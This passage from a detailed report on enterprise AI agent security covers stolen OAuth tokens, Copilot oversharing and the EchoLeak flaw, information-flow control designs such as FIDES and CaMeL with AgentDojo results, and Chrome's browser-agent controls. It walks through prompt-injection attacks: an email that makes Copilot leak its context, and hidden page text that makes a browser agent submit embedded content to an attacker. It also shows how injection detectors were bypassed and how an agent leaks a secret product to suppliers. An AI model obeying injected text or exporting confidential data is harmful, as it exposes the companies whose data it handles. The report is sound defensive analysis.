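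Intruders had stolen tokens from another AI vendor in August 2025, and that theft had more victims. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Salesloft, intruders entered its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of Salesforce data, which they searched for passwords and cloud keys. The intruders also read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift, but the tokens gave no access to other accounts at those companies. Google told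 The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). These victims were Salesloft customers and had presumably decided as companies to use Drift, whereas Vercel had no contract with Context.ai.

### Requiring approval for new applications

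By default, Google Workspace lets users sign in to any third-party application, and the application can request any of the user's data that an administrator has not restricted. Administrators can choose one of two stricter settings. One allows only applications that request nothing beyond a name, an email address and a profile picture. The other blocks every application that an administrator has not configured. Either would have prevented the Vercel employee from granting "Allow All" to an application nobody had reviewed. Vercel hasn't published its settings, but Context.ai's description fits the default.

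Employees who want to try a tool then have to wait. Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) announced that business customers could let blocked users request access. According to Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests*, each request joins a list where an administrator can allow the application, block it or dismiss the request. A change can take up to 24 hours to apply, and an application drops off the list if nobody configures it within six months. Even a quick approval may come too late for an employee who wants to test a slide generator before an afternoon meeting. The employee may instead use a personal account and upload the company's documents by hand, which creates a copy that the administrator cannot see or revoke access to.

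Microsoft has changed its default so that users must ask an administrator before a third-party application can read files and sites, according to a Microsoft notice quoted in Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025). Companies can still choose a looser setting, such as the one described in Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings*, which lets users consent only to permissions the company has classified as low impact. According to Maester's *Default Authorization Settings*, Microsoft recommends letting users approve selected permissions for applications from verified publishers, while under the security baseline from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, only administrators may consent.

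CISA's rule is safer only if administrators review requests properly, and even a proper review has limits. An administrator at Vercel could have seen that the suite requested too much access, but could hardly have known that an intruder would get into Context.ai. The companies that connected Drift had presumably already made a similar decision. TechRepublic recommends adjusting access for each application and talking to employees about the risks, rather than shutting everything off without explanation. Companies can also vary the rules by team, since Google (2024) made these controls available for separate organisational units. A team that tests new tools could have looser rules, preferably if its accounts cannot be used to reach customers' passwords.

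### Limiting scopes

Google also lets an administrator approve an application for certain scopes only. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, the administrator can restrict high-risk scopes, which include reading and sending mail, and still let users share individual Drive files they select. An employee could then have asked the suite to make slides from three chosen documents, and an attacker with the stolen token could have opened those documents and perhaps little else. Whether this would have stopped the takeover depends on the step that neither company has explained, but a token without access to mail or the rest of Drive would have been much less useful to the attacker.

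The employee loses whatever the agent would have done with the missing access. An agent limited to selected files can't find last year's presentation or check a colleague's email for the new figures. Google tells developers to disable features whose scopes the user has not granted, so parts of the product may be unavailable. The request process does not help here, because Google offers it only for applications that no administrator has configured.

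### Finding, expiring and revoking grants

Google gives administrators an inventory of the applications that have accessed company data, showing how many users each one has and which services it has requested. Details typically appear a day or two after an employee grants access, so the inventory cannot prevent the grant. At Vercel, it might have shown an unfamiliar application with one user and very broad access, and an administrator could have asked the employee whether they still needed it. Employees would notice little beyond an occasional question like this. But somebody has to read the list, and unusual entries are easy to miss in a company that has connected hundreds of applications. Once Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's application, other companies could search their own inventories for it.

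Expiry would limit how long a forgotten or stolen grant works. Google Cloud has a session control that can make users log in again every one to 24 hours, but among third-party applications it affects only those that request access to Google Cloud itself, so it would not normally cover an office suite. If a similar limit had applied to the Vercel employee's grant, a token stolen in March would have stopped working within a day, although an intruder still inside Context.ai could have taken the next one. Daily expiry would also stop an agent in the middle of an overnight job until its user logged in again. Google warns developers that long-running server jobs fail this way when they depend on a user's credentials. Monthly expiry would interrupt less work, but it would have given the Drift intruders enough time, since their thefts took about ten days.

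An administrator who learns of a theft can revoke the tokens at once. *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace*, a guide from Trelica, which sells software for managing such applications, recommends also blocking the application, because an employee can grant access again after revocation. Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft. Context.ai knew about the intrusion in March but did not learn until April that tokens had probably been stolen. If it had told every user in March to disconnect the suite as a precaution, Vercel's employee could have cancelled the grant then, though neither company has said when the attacker first used the token.

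Revoking tokens as a precaution interrupts work for people whose tokens nobody has misused. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August 2025, and customers had to reconnect the application. Eight days later, after finding that the intruders had read mail, Google switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace for all customers while it investigated.

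## Confidential files and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Vercel employee connected an outside company to work files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, needs no such connection because Microsoft already stores the customer's mail and documents. Microsoft says this data stays inside the Microsoft 365 service and that Copilot can reach only what the signed-in employee may open. Copilot therefore has inherited permissions for reading. Two faults disclosed in 2025 and 2026 did not let Copilot read more than the employee could, but one could have let an outsider extract internal data, and the other made Copilot summarise emails that companies had told it to leave out.

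### How Copilot finds company data

A language model does not contain a company's mail, so Copilot has to look up relevant material for each request. When an employee types a question, Copilot searches the company's mail, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the interface to data stored in Microsoft 365, and adds what it finds to the question. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The model then writes an answer from the combined text, which is its context. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that the employee does not see the added text.

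According to Microsoft, Copilot's search returns only items the employee has permission to view. The company's login rules, such as requiring a second factor, control who can use Copilot but don't affect which files it finds.

This design depends on the permissions being right. Suppose someone in human resources saves a spreadsheet of planned redundencies in a folder that the whole company can open. For years nobody notices, because nobody outside the department knows the folder exists. Then an employee asks Copilot what is planned for their team, and the spreadsheet is the most relevant document it can find. Copilot has followed the permissions correctly, but the file was protected only because people didn't know where it was, and that protection fails once an assistant can search everything the employee can open.

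Microsoft calls this oversharing and presented its data loss prevention rules for Copilot as a way to reduce it. Correcting the sharing is a more direct remedy, but that can mean reviewing years of folders. Administrators can also hide whole sites from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends this setting to every company with Copilot licences. An employee who needs a document from a hidden site must then find it without Copilot.

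### Sensitivity labels and DLP rules

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a company attaches to a file or an email. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a certain label, though the employee can still open the item directly. Office365ITPros tested such a rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft noted in 2025 documentation that a blocked item could still appear in an answer's citations, so a revealing file name might remain visible.

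The label rule covers what Copilot retrieves, but administrators can also block prompts based on what employees type. In an example from Microsoft, a company blocks any prompt that contains a Canadian address or an EU debit card number.

Microsoft extended the label rule to emails between June and September 2025, according to a notice copied in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*. For files, the rule at first worked only on those stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, because the software looked up a file's label by its web address. A copy on a laptop was therefore unprotected, even if the company had labeled it correctly and written the right rule. A later notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, announced that the Office program would supply the label instead, so the rule would also cover files on an employee's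 own disk.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract internal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability catalogue, lists its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

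The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot could retrieve the email while answering a question on another subject. Text in the email then directed the model to sensitive information elsewhere in its context, and that information could leave the company through Copilot's answer. The attacker could have obtained anything in the context, including earlier chat messages and files that Copilot had retrieved.

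Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have done, but no company is known to have lost data through it. Ravia's employer sells protection against such attacks and had reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it critical.

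The model's context contained both an email from outside the company and confidential internal files, and nothing reliably stopped the email from directing what the model did with the files. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". The permission check had worked, because the employee could open both the email and the files. But the email's sender could not open the files and could have used the employee's right to do so through Copilot, which made Copilot a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

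Microsoft had a classifier that screened for injected instructions. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, lists it among several safeguards that the attack evaded. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, described the flaw as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but an assistant that can't read private data or incoming mail is of little use in an office.

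Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, but Microsoft has since added one that probably would. In the summer of 2026 it began to offer a DLP control that keeps emails from external or untrusted domains out of Copilot, according to another notice copied by itelio. With this control on, Copilot cannot summarise emails from customers or suppliers, which a legal team might accept more readily than a sales team.

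### Labelled emails in Copilot Chat

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though a DLP policy should have excluded them. In service notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. On 10 February, Microsoft said that it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by 24 February. It later told Windows Report that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*).

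Office365ITPros, whose own Microsoft 365 account was among those affected, asks whether the fault had always existed or was introduced by a later change. The rule for emails began to reach customers only in June 2025, so the fault could have lasted about eight months at most. The publication also finds it odd that testing missed the problem, because Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential mail.

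Microsoft stresses that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is a fair point about the size of the harm, because Copilot summarized emails the employee had written and showed the summaries to that same employee. Nobody has reported that an outsider obtained anything.

But companies had written the rule to keep protected emails from Copilot, not from the employees whose mailboxes held them. If a company had promised a client to keep its documents away from AI tools, Copilot broke that promise as soon as it processed an email about them. Another company might worry about an attack like EchoLeak, which could reach only what was in the model's context, so keeping an email out of that context would protect it. An employee might also paste Copilot's summary into a new message that has no label, and a rule that depends on labels would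 not block it. Microsoft conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is designed to exclude protected content.

### Permission to read, process and send

In both cases the employee had the right to read the data. As with the report for the partner, that right did not determine whether a model could process the data or where the result could go. The company had refused to let a model process the labelled emails, and the problem in EchoLeak was the destination of the result.

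A label rule like Microsoft's either blocks all processing of a file or allows all of it. If a sales forecast is labeled confidential, Copilot cannot use it even to prepare an internal note for a manager who is allowed to see the figures. If the company lifts the rule so that the manager can have the note, the rule no longer restricts where the note goes. The company would often prefer to let the model use the forecast and restrict what happens to the result.

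### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and recalculating them whenever a program combines or transforms the data. It checks the labels when the agent is about to act, for example by sending an email. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed a version for AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

Suppose an agent summarises a public price list and a confidential sales forecast. There are two labels, public and confidential, and confidential is the stricter. A combination takes the strictest label of anything that went into it:

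public ⊔ confidential = confidential

The summary is now confidential, so the system blocks the agent from emailing it to Alice at the partner company. The system does not have to detect anything secret in the wording, as a DLP rule that searches for sensitive content would.

A label can also be a list of permitted readers, and the system then combines two labels by keeping only the people who are on both lists. If everyone may read the price list but only Dana and Eli may read the forecast, the readers of the summary are

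everyone ∩ {Dana, Eli} = {Dana, Eli}

The agent may send the summary to Eli but not to Alice. In general, it may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents.

Costa and colleagues also track integrity, meaning whether an untrusted person could have written or altered the data. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. Their policy has two main rules:

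- **Consequential actions** such as payments may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take them or the details of the action.
- **Confidential data** may go only to people who are allowed to read everything it came from.

The confidentiality rule alone does not stop prompt injection. A malicious email could still cause the agent to send Eli a misleading summary, but the agent could not send the forecast to Alice. The rule on consequential actions covers attacks that don't leak anything, such as an injected request to pay a false invoice.

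### CaMeL and FIDES

With these rules alone, once an ordinary agent reads an email from outside, its whole context is untrusted, and the system refuses every consequential action for the rest of the task. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out. The other processes the untrusted data and has no tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the interpreter that connects them, which runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. For the partner report, the program would name Alice as the recipient before anything had read the sales records. An instruction in those records to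 send a copy to Bob could not add a step to the program.

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, lets its main model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have a tool send the variable's contents without reading them itself. For a summary, it can call an isolated model, whose output goes into another variable. When the next step depends on the text, such as on whether an email contains a meeting request, the main model can request an answer limited to yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

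Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks covering email and calendars, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, and the attacks use instructions injected into the data that the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL's design to groups of agents, describes the design's reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

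Costa and colleagues give figures for each group of tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, these were the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
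| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Against the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With the policy enforced, none succeeded against either an ordinary agent or FIDES. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the team inspected them and found that they were harmless or wrongly scored. Enforcement therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policy would otherwise have prevented. With GPT-4o they recovered only a small share of those tasks, since FIDES completed half of all tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84 percent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same policy grew from 8 points to 16. Costa and colleagues describe the overall loss as modest, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o figures.

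Some failures were mistakes by the model, such as mixing up variable names, but most were refusals that the policy required. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, such as by paying a bill. If an outsider could have written the file, the policy forbids what the user requested, and a better model would not change that. In 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks, the agent's next step depended on what it found in the data, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks. A company whose staff mostly ask for summaries would therefore have far fewer tasks blocked than one whose agents handle incoming invoices.

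The perfect security result also depended on favourable labels. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so the team marked as untrusted every type of data that an attack in the test used. A company can't choose labels this way because it doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from.

EchoLeak would have tested another weak point in FIDES, which checks actions taken through tools but by default treats an answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, data leaked through the answer itself. Costa and colleagues note that the system can also check answers where necessary, as it clearly is for an assistant whose display can contact outside servers.

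### Results from 2026

Later work confirms that strict policies stop attacks, and it found at least as large a drop in completed tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used its own system, FORGE, to apply FIDES's policy on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2 percent of the tasks under that policy, 62.5 percent under a policy based on where each piece of data came from, and 83.7 percent with only AgentDojo's built-in defence, in which a model uses the user's request to choose which tools are permitted. The 33.2 percent figure measures the policy without the FIDES planner, so it corresponds more closely to the middle column of the table than to the last.

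*SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans before it acts. Adding information-flow control reduced the tasks it completed from 53 percent to 29 percent. It also reduced successful attacks from four in 949 attempts, all in banking, to zero. With so few attacks succeeding beforehand, planning first had apparently provided most of the protection. Whether stopping the last four justifies losing nearly half the completed tasks depends on what the agent can do. A bank might accept that loss for an agent that makes payments, but almost nobody would for one that books meeting rooms.

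These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and agents. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of the bill to be paid, so even a perfectly safe agent would fail. Runs without attacks are therefore a better measure of lost work. The paper also found that a detector for injected text reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 61 percent with no defence to 32 percent.

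Other researchers have tried to get more work done under the same policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a system built on FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner information about the policy so that the agent can look for a permitted route from the start, and it asks a person only about actions that fail the check. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that responds to a refusal by searching for a recovery that the company's policy already permits, whereas FIDES would tell the model about the refusal and leave it to try something else. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will fail at fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely for failures caused by poor planning, but not for cases where the policy forbids the agent to act on a bill.

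### Missing, wrong and overly strict labels

All of these systems assume that the data has labels, but much of an ordinary company's data has none, so the system needs a default. If unlabelled files count as public, the agent can send a redundancy spreadsheet anywhere, and if they count as confidential, it can send almost nothing outside the company until somebody has worked through the archive. Costa and colleagues mention a compromise for integrity labels, in which a document is marked as trusted after a detector finds no injected text in it. The guarantee then depends on the detector's accuracy, and EchoLeak got past a detector of this kind.

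A wrong label leads to a wrong decision even when every check works. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, though someone may have since forwarded it to others. This error makes the label too strict. An employee who marks a merger plan "General" to avoid a warning makes a more dangerous mistake, because the label is then too permissive. Correct labels aren't enough either, since the emails affected by the faulty Copilot release in early 2026 had the right label and policy.

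The restrictions on an agent's output build up as it works. The summary of the price list and the forecast is confidential even if it contains nothing from the forecast, because the system cannot tell which parts of its context the model used. After a morning's work, an agent may be unable to write to any customer because one of the fifty files it read was confidential. Starting a new session for each task helps. Researchers have also tried to identify the passages that influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone, which can give the answer a less restrictive label but takes extra computation.

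The rules can also be wrong. *Environment Steering* (2026) used a language model to write data rules for each task. For a request to summarise one patient's recent visit, the model produced a sensible rule against mentioning other patients. According to the paper, some of the rules may be too strict or irrelevant, and others may be too permissive or missing.

When a label or rule is too strict, companies need a way to make exceptions. Releasing confidential data under an agreed policy is called declassification. For example, a finance director might approve sharing a forecast with one named partner. Zhou and Zhang warn against letting an agent base this decision on whatever text it has read. Suppose the agent checks a document for a yes or no answer on whether a draft is approved for external release. FIDES could treat the answer as fairly safe because it is too short to contain an injected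 instruction. But a false yes would release the whole draft, so the system also has to check that the answer came from someone with the authority to approve the release.

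## Agents in the work browser: block them or restrict them

Copilot searches data that Microsoft stores for the company, but a browser agent can work on any website the employee can open, from the payroll system to a supplier's order form. The employee has usually logged in to these sites already, so nobody has to issue the agent a token or connect it to each site.

### Inside the employee's sessions

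When an employee logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to identify the employee. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site normally treats its clicks as the employee's. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI assistants and found that all seven could read pages personalised for the logged-in user.

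A browser's same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading or changing another site's content. If an employee has the payroll system open in one tab and a malicious page in the next, the page can't read the salaries. But the employee can read both tabs and could copy a salary from one to the other, and so could an agent that works on both sites.

Much of an agent's value comes from carrying information between sites in this way. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post about Chrome for companies, gives the example of an agent that logs in to several billing sites, collects the invoices and reconciles them. But any page the agent reads along the way may contain injected instructions to take data to a site that should not have it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the separation between sites is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

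### Gartner's advice to block

In December 2025 Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could adequately manage the risks. It said that default settings "prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. A malicious page can inject instructions, and a phishing page can trick the agent into giving away a password. Even without an attacker, the agent can make reasoning errors, such as booking the wrong flights. Confidential text from open pages may go to the AI provider's servers. Gartner also expected some employees to have the agent complete their security training.

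Gartner doubted that anyone would eliminate all of these risks, and said organisations with low risk tolerance might need to block AI browsers for longer. Understanding the risks would take "years, not months", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. For companies that still want AI browsers, Gartner recommended a thorough risk analysis, strict policies, continuous monitoring and a very short list of permitted applications, according to Information Security Buzz. Gartner also wanted employees to keep highly sensitive data out of the active tab while the assistant is working, Decision Marketing reported in *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*.

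The advice is hard to apply. Gartner defined an AI browser as one with an AI sidebar and an agent that can complete tasks on websites. Thurrott pointed out that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already fitted that definition, and that Google was adding an agent to Chrome. A company can keep an unfamiliar browser such as Perplexity's Comet off its allow-list, but few would remove both Edge and Chrome. Most would have to switch off the agent inside the browser instead.

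Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that banning a browser doesn't address the cause of the risks, which is the agent and its cloud service. The article is right about the cause, but switching off the agent would still remove most of the risks. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 made a better objection in Infosecurity Magazine, that blanket bans rarely last. An employee who collects forty invoices a month may be tempted to run the agent on a personal laptop, where the company has no controls.

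Gartner does not appear to have revised the advice. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) quotes a newer Gartner forecast that a quarter of organisations will use at least one secure enterprise browser by 2028, up from about a tenth. These browsers give a company more control over data and extensions, so the forecast is compatible with keeping agents switched off. Vendors have continued to release agents. Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in August 2026, according to a reference in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026).

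### How Google restricts the agent in Chrome

Google wants companies to let employees use auto browse, its Gemini-based agent, under company rules. In April, Still and Berschadski (2026) announced in *New ways to navigate the AI era* that administrators could turn it on for eligible Workspace users in the US. However, Google's undated help page, *Gemini in Chrome*, lists it as unavailable to users with company-managed accounts. In August, Berschadski set out how the agent should work with company controls. Much of the technical detail comes from *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post by Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team.

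**Access and DLP.** The agent has the same access and export rules as its user. Chrome Enterprise Premium, which costs $6 per user a month, runs data loss prevention (DLP) inside the browser. According to Google's *Protect Chrome users with Chrome Enterprise Premium*, an administrator can write a rule for an event such as uploading a file, pasting text or opening a site, and Chrome then blocks the event, warns the user or records it. Berschadski says the product also inspects the agent's data flows in real time.

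**Site limits.** For each task, Chrome decides which sites are relevant. Parker's design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. In the invoice task, the lists would include the billing sites and the accounting application. The agent would never receive an advertiser's content embedded in a billing page, because the advertiser's site would not be listed. Before the agent can visit a new site, a separate check that doesn't read web content has to approve it. Chrome also blocks any web address the model composes unless it is a known public one, because a made-up address can carry private data in its text.

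A second Gemini model, the critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the web page, so text hidden in the page cannot reach it directly. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired the critic. After a veto the agent can plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the agent, but argues that it also has a simpler job.

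**Human confirmation.** Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", wording that allows for mistakes in recognising such actions. Berschadski makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires approval before "any high-stakes action", such as finalising a contract, submitting a payment or sending a mass email.

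The agent lists its steps in the browser tab, where the employee can stop it, and Chrome's history marks pages the agent visited in the background. This would help an employee tell the agent's actions from their own. A website's own log would still show only the employee, and Berschadski doesn't say whether company administrators receive the marked history.

### Can the agent export what its user cannot?

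Berschadski writes that if an employee isn't authorised to access or export certain data, the employee's agents won't be either. The claim about access is easy to believe, because the agent works in the employee's session.

The part about exporting depends on the DLP rules, and each rule covers only certain events and content. Google's examples for administrators are uploads, downloads, pasting, printing and visits to sites. But an agent can also read a customer record on an internal page and type it into a form elsewhere. An employee could do the same but would soon tire, while an agent could retype hundreds of records. Google's promise to inspect the agent's data flows may cover typed text, but Berschadski does not mention typing. A company can test this by putting an invented customer record on a page that employees may not copy from and asking the agent to enter it into an outside form.

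Chrome's DLP has had other gaps. Before version 147, its scans skipped encrypted files and files over 50 MB, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). In March, the notes still listed support for dragged content as upcoming. In July, Rafa's *Configure Chrome Enterprise Premium DLP Templates* (2026) described a scan of up to 10 MB of text in a file. Both employees and agents could have used these gaps, so the gaps don't disprove Berschadski's claim.

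They do show that an employee can export more than the company would want. Companies accept this with employees because they expect people to know what not to tell a supplier. Even if Google's claim is entirely true, the agent has the employee's technical limits without that knowledge.

### Three quotes for a motor

Suppose a buyer at a kitchen appliance company asks the agent to get quotes for electric motors from three new suppliers. The buyer often requests quotes and is allowed to open the internal production plan, which gives the quantity and delivery date and says the motors are for a coffee machine the company hasn't announced. On each supplier's form, the agent requests a quote for 40,000 motors by March and enters "new coffee machine" in the box for intended use.

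Three outside companies now know about the coffee machine, even though nobody attacked the agent and the buyer had permission to read the plan, visit the sites and send the forms. A buyer filling in the forms by hand would probably not have mentioned the machine.

| Control | Would it catch the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Access rules | No. The buyer may open the plan and all three suppliers' sites. |
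| DLP | Only if a rule covers the plan or the product, and Chrome applies it to text the agent types. |
| Site limits | No. The task needs all of these sites. |
| Critic | Probably not. Sending a quote request serves the buyer's goal, and nothing tells the critic that the product is secret. |
| Human confirmation | Perhaps, if the agent pauses before sending and the buyer reads the box. |
| Log | Not in time, though it could help the company investigate. |

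The confirmation gives the company its best chance, but a quote request is not among Berschadski's three examples. It might count as a message under Parker's description. Even if it does, the buyer could read the first form carefully and approve the other two without reading them.

The controls should work better against an attacker. If an attacker hid text on a supplier's page instructing the agent to post the production plan on a file-sharing site, the site limits should block that unrelated site, and the critic would have a clear reason to veto the action. If the instructions were to paste the plan into that supplier's own form, the site limits would not help, because the agent needs to type there.

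*SPIDES* (2026) proposes information-flow control for browser agents. This control could block the typed text because it came from the production plan. But if the whole plan had a single label, the control would also block the quantity, which the suppliers need to give a price. The company could label the fields separately or have the buyer approve the exact text.

### The 50 percent figure

The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* (2026) says Google reported a 50 percent reduction in content transfers to unauthorised AI platforms at organisations using Chrome's DLP restrictions. The figure appears to come from a single customer, Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Google's *Strengthen browser security with Chrome Enterprise Premium* quotes Nick Reva, then Snap's head of corporate security engineering, as saying that Snap had set up restrictions and warnings for sharing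 sensitive information in applications such as generative AI platforms, and had "noticed a noteworthy 50% reduction in content transfers".

Reva's statement dates from April 2024, when Vumetric's *Chrome Enterprise gets Premium security but you have to pay for it* (2024) carried it. The Stack traced it to a press release for the product's launch. It therefore describes how employees behaved well before Chrome had an agent. Reva did not say how Snap counted transfers, over what period, or how many were unauthorised. Google's later account of the customer, *Snap*, says that DLP reduced sensitive transfers but gives no percentage.

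Even if the fall at Snap was measured well, the same might not happen with agents. A warning works by making a person reconsider, and Berschadski doesn't explain whether the agent or the employee would receive it.

### Independent tests from 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, before Google's August description. They asked each assistant to summarise a page with an embedded frame from another site. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Comet and the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser all read the embedded content. Chrome with Gemini read other tabs only if the user included them.

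An attacker could exploit this with a page that embeds a sensitive site and contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary, the instructions tell the agent to include the embedded content and type the result into a form that submits itself to the attacker. The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other pages to embed it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed this attack on Atlas. On Chrome they found only the preconditions, so an attacker would still need a successful injection. They did not try to develop sophisticated injections.

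The result for Chrome is consistent with Parker's admission that Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act, without a separate list of sites it may read. Berschadski doesn't say in the post whether Google has since added that list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome decides that a site is relevant to a task.

*Claude, Gemini, Comet* (Notebookcheck, August 2026) reported that the security company Zenity took over five browser agents, including Gemini in Chrome, using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, and its demonstrations don't show how often such attacks would work. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a more systematic test, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries private data from one site to another without noticing and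 refusing the attacker's instruction. Parker says that Google uses attack success rates from its own automated tests to check its changes, but gives no figures.

There is even less public evidence about some other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no third-party testing of Comet and no safety evaluation specific to the agent. The index describes Comet as working without approval steps once it has started.

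### Blocking the agent on some sites

Google's policies let an administrator turn auto browse off entirely, or allow or block it on specific sites. The appliance company could allow it on billing and suppliers' sites and block it on the production plan, payroll and customer records. It could also block it on the security training site, which would easily address one of Gartner's worries.

The buyer would then look up the quantity and date and give them to the agent, which could fill in all three forms without reading about the coffee machine. That takes the buyer a minute or two. Supplying the data by hand takes much longer for tasks that use a lot of internal data, such as reconciling a month of invoices against the company's accounts. The company should also check that blocking a site stops the agent from both clicking on its pages and reading them, even when the employee shares a page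 from an open tab.

Some assistants are safer because they can do less. Firefox's assistant passed on a page's main text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and left out embedded frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged Firefox, Edge and Brave to have stronger security but more limited agents than Chrome, Comet or Atlas. A limited assistant may be enough for employees who mainly want summaries. For those who need an agent to act, judging by the 2026 tests, it is better to start with a short list of permitted sites than to allow every site and rely on the critic to catch mistakes.

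## Personal agents on work computers: OpenClaw and its successors

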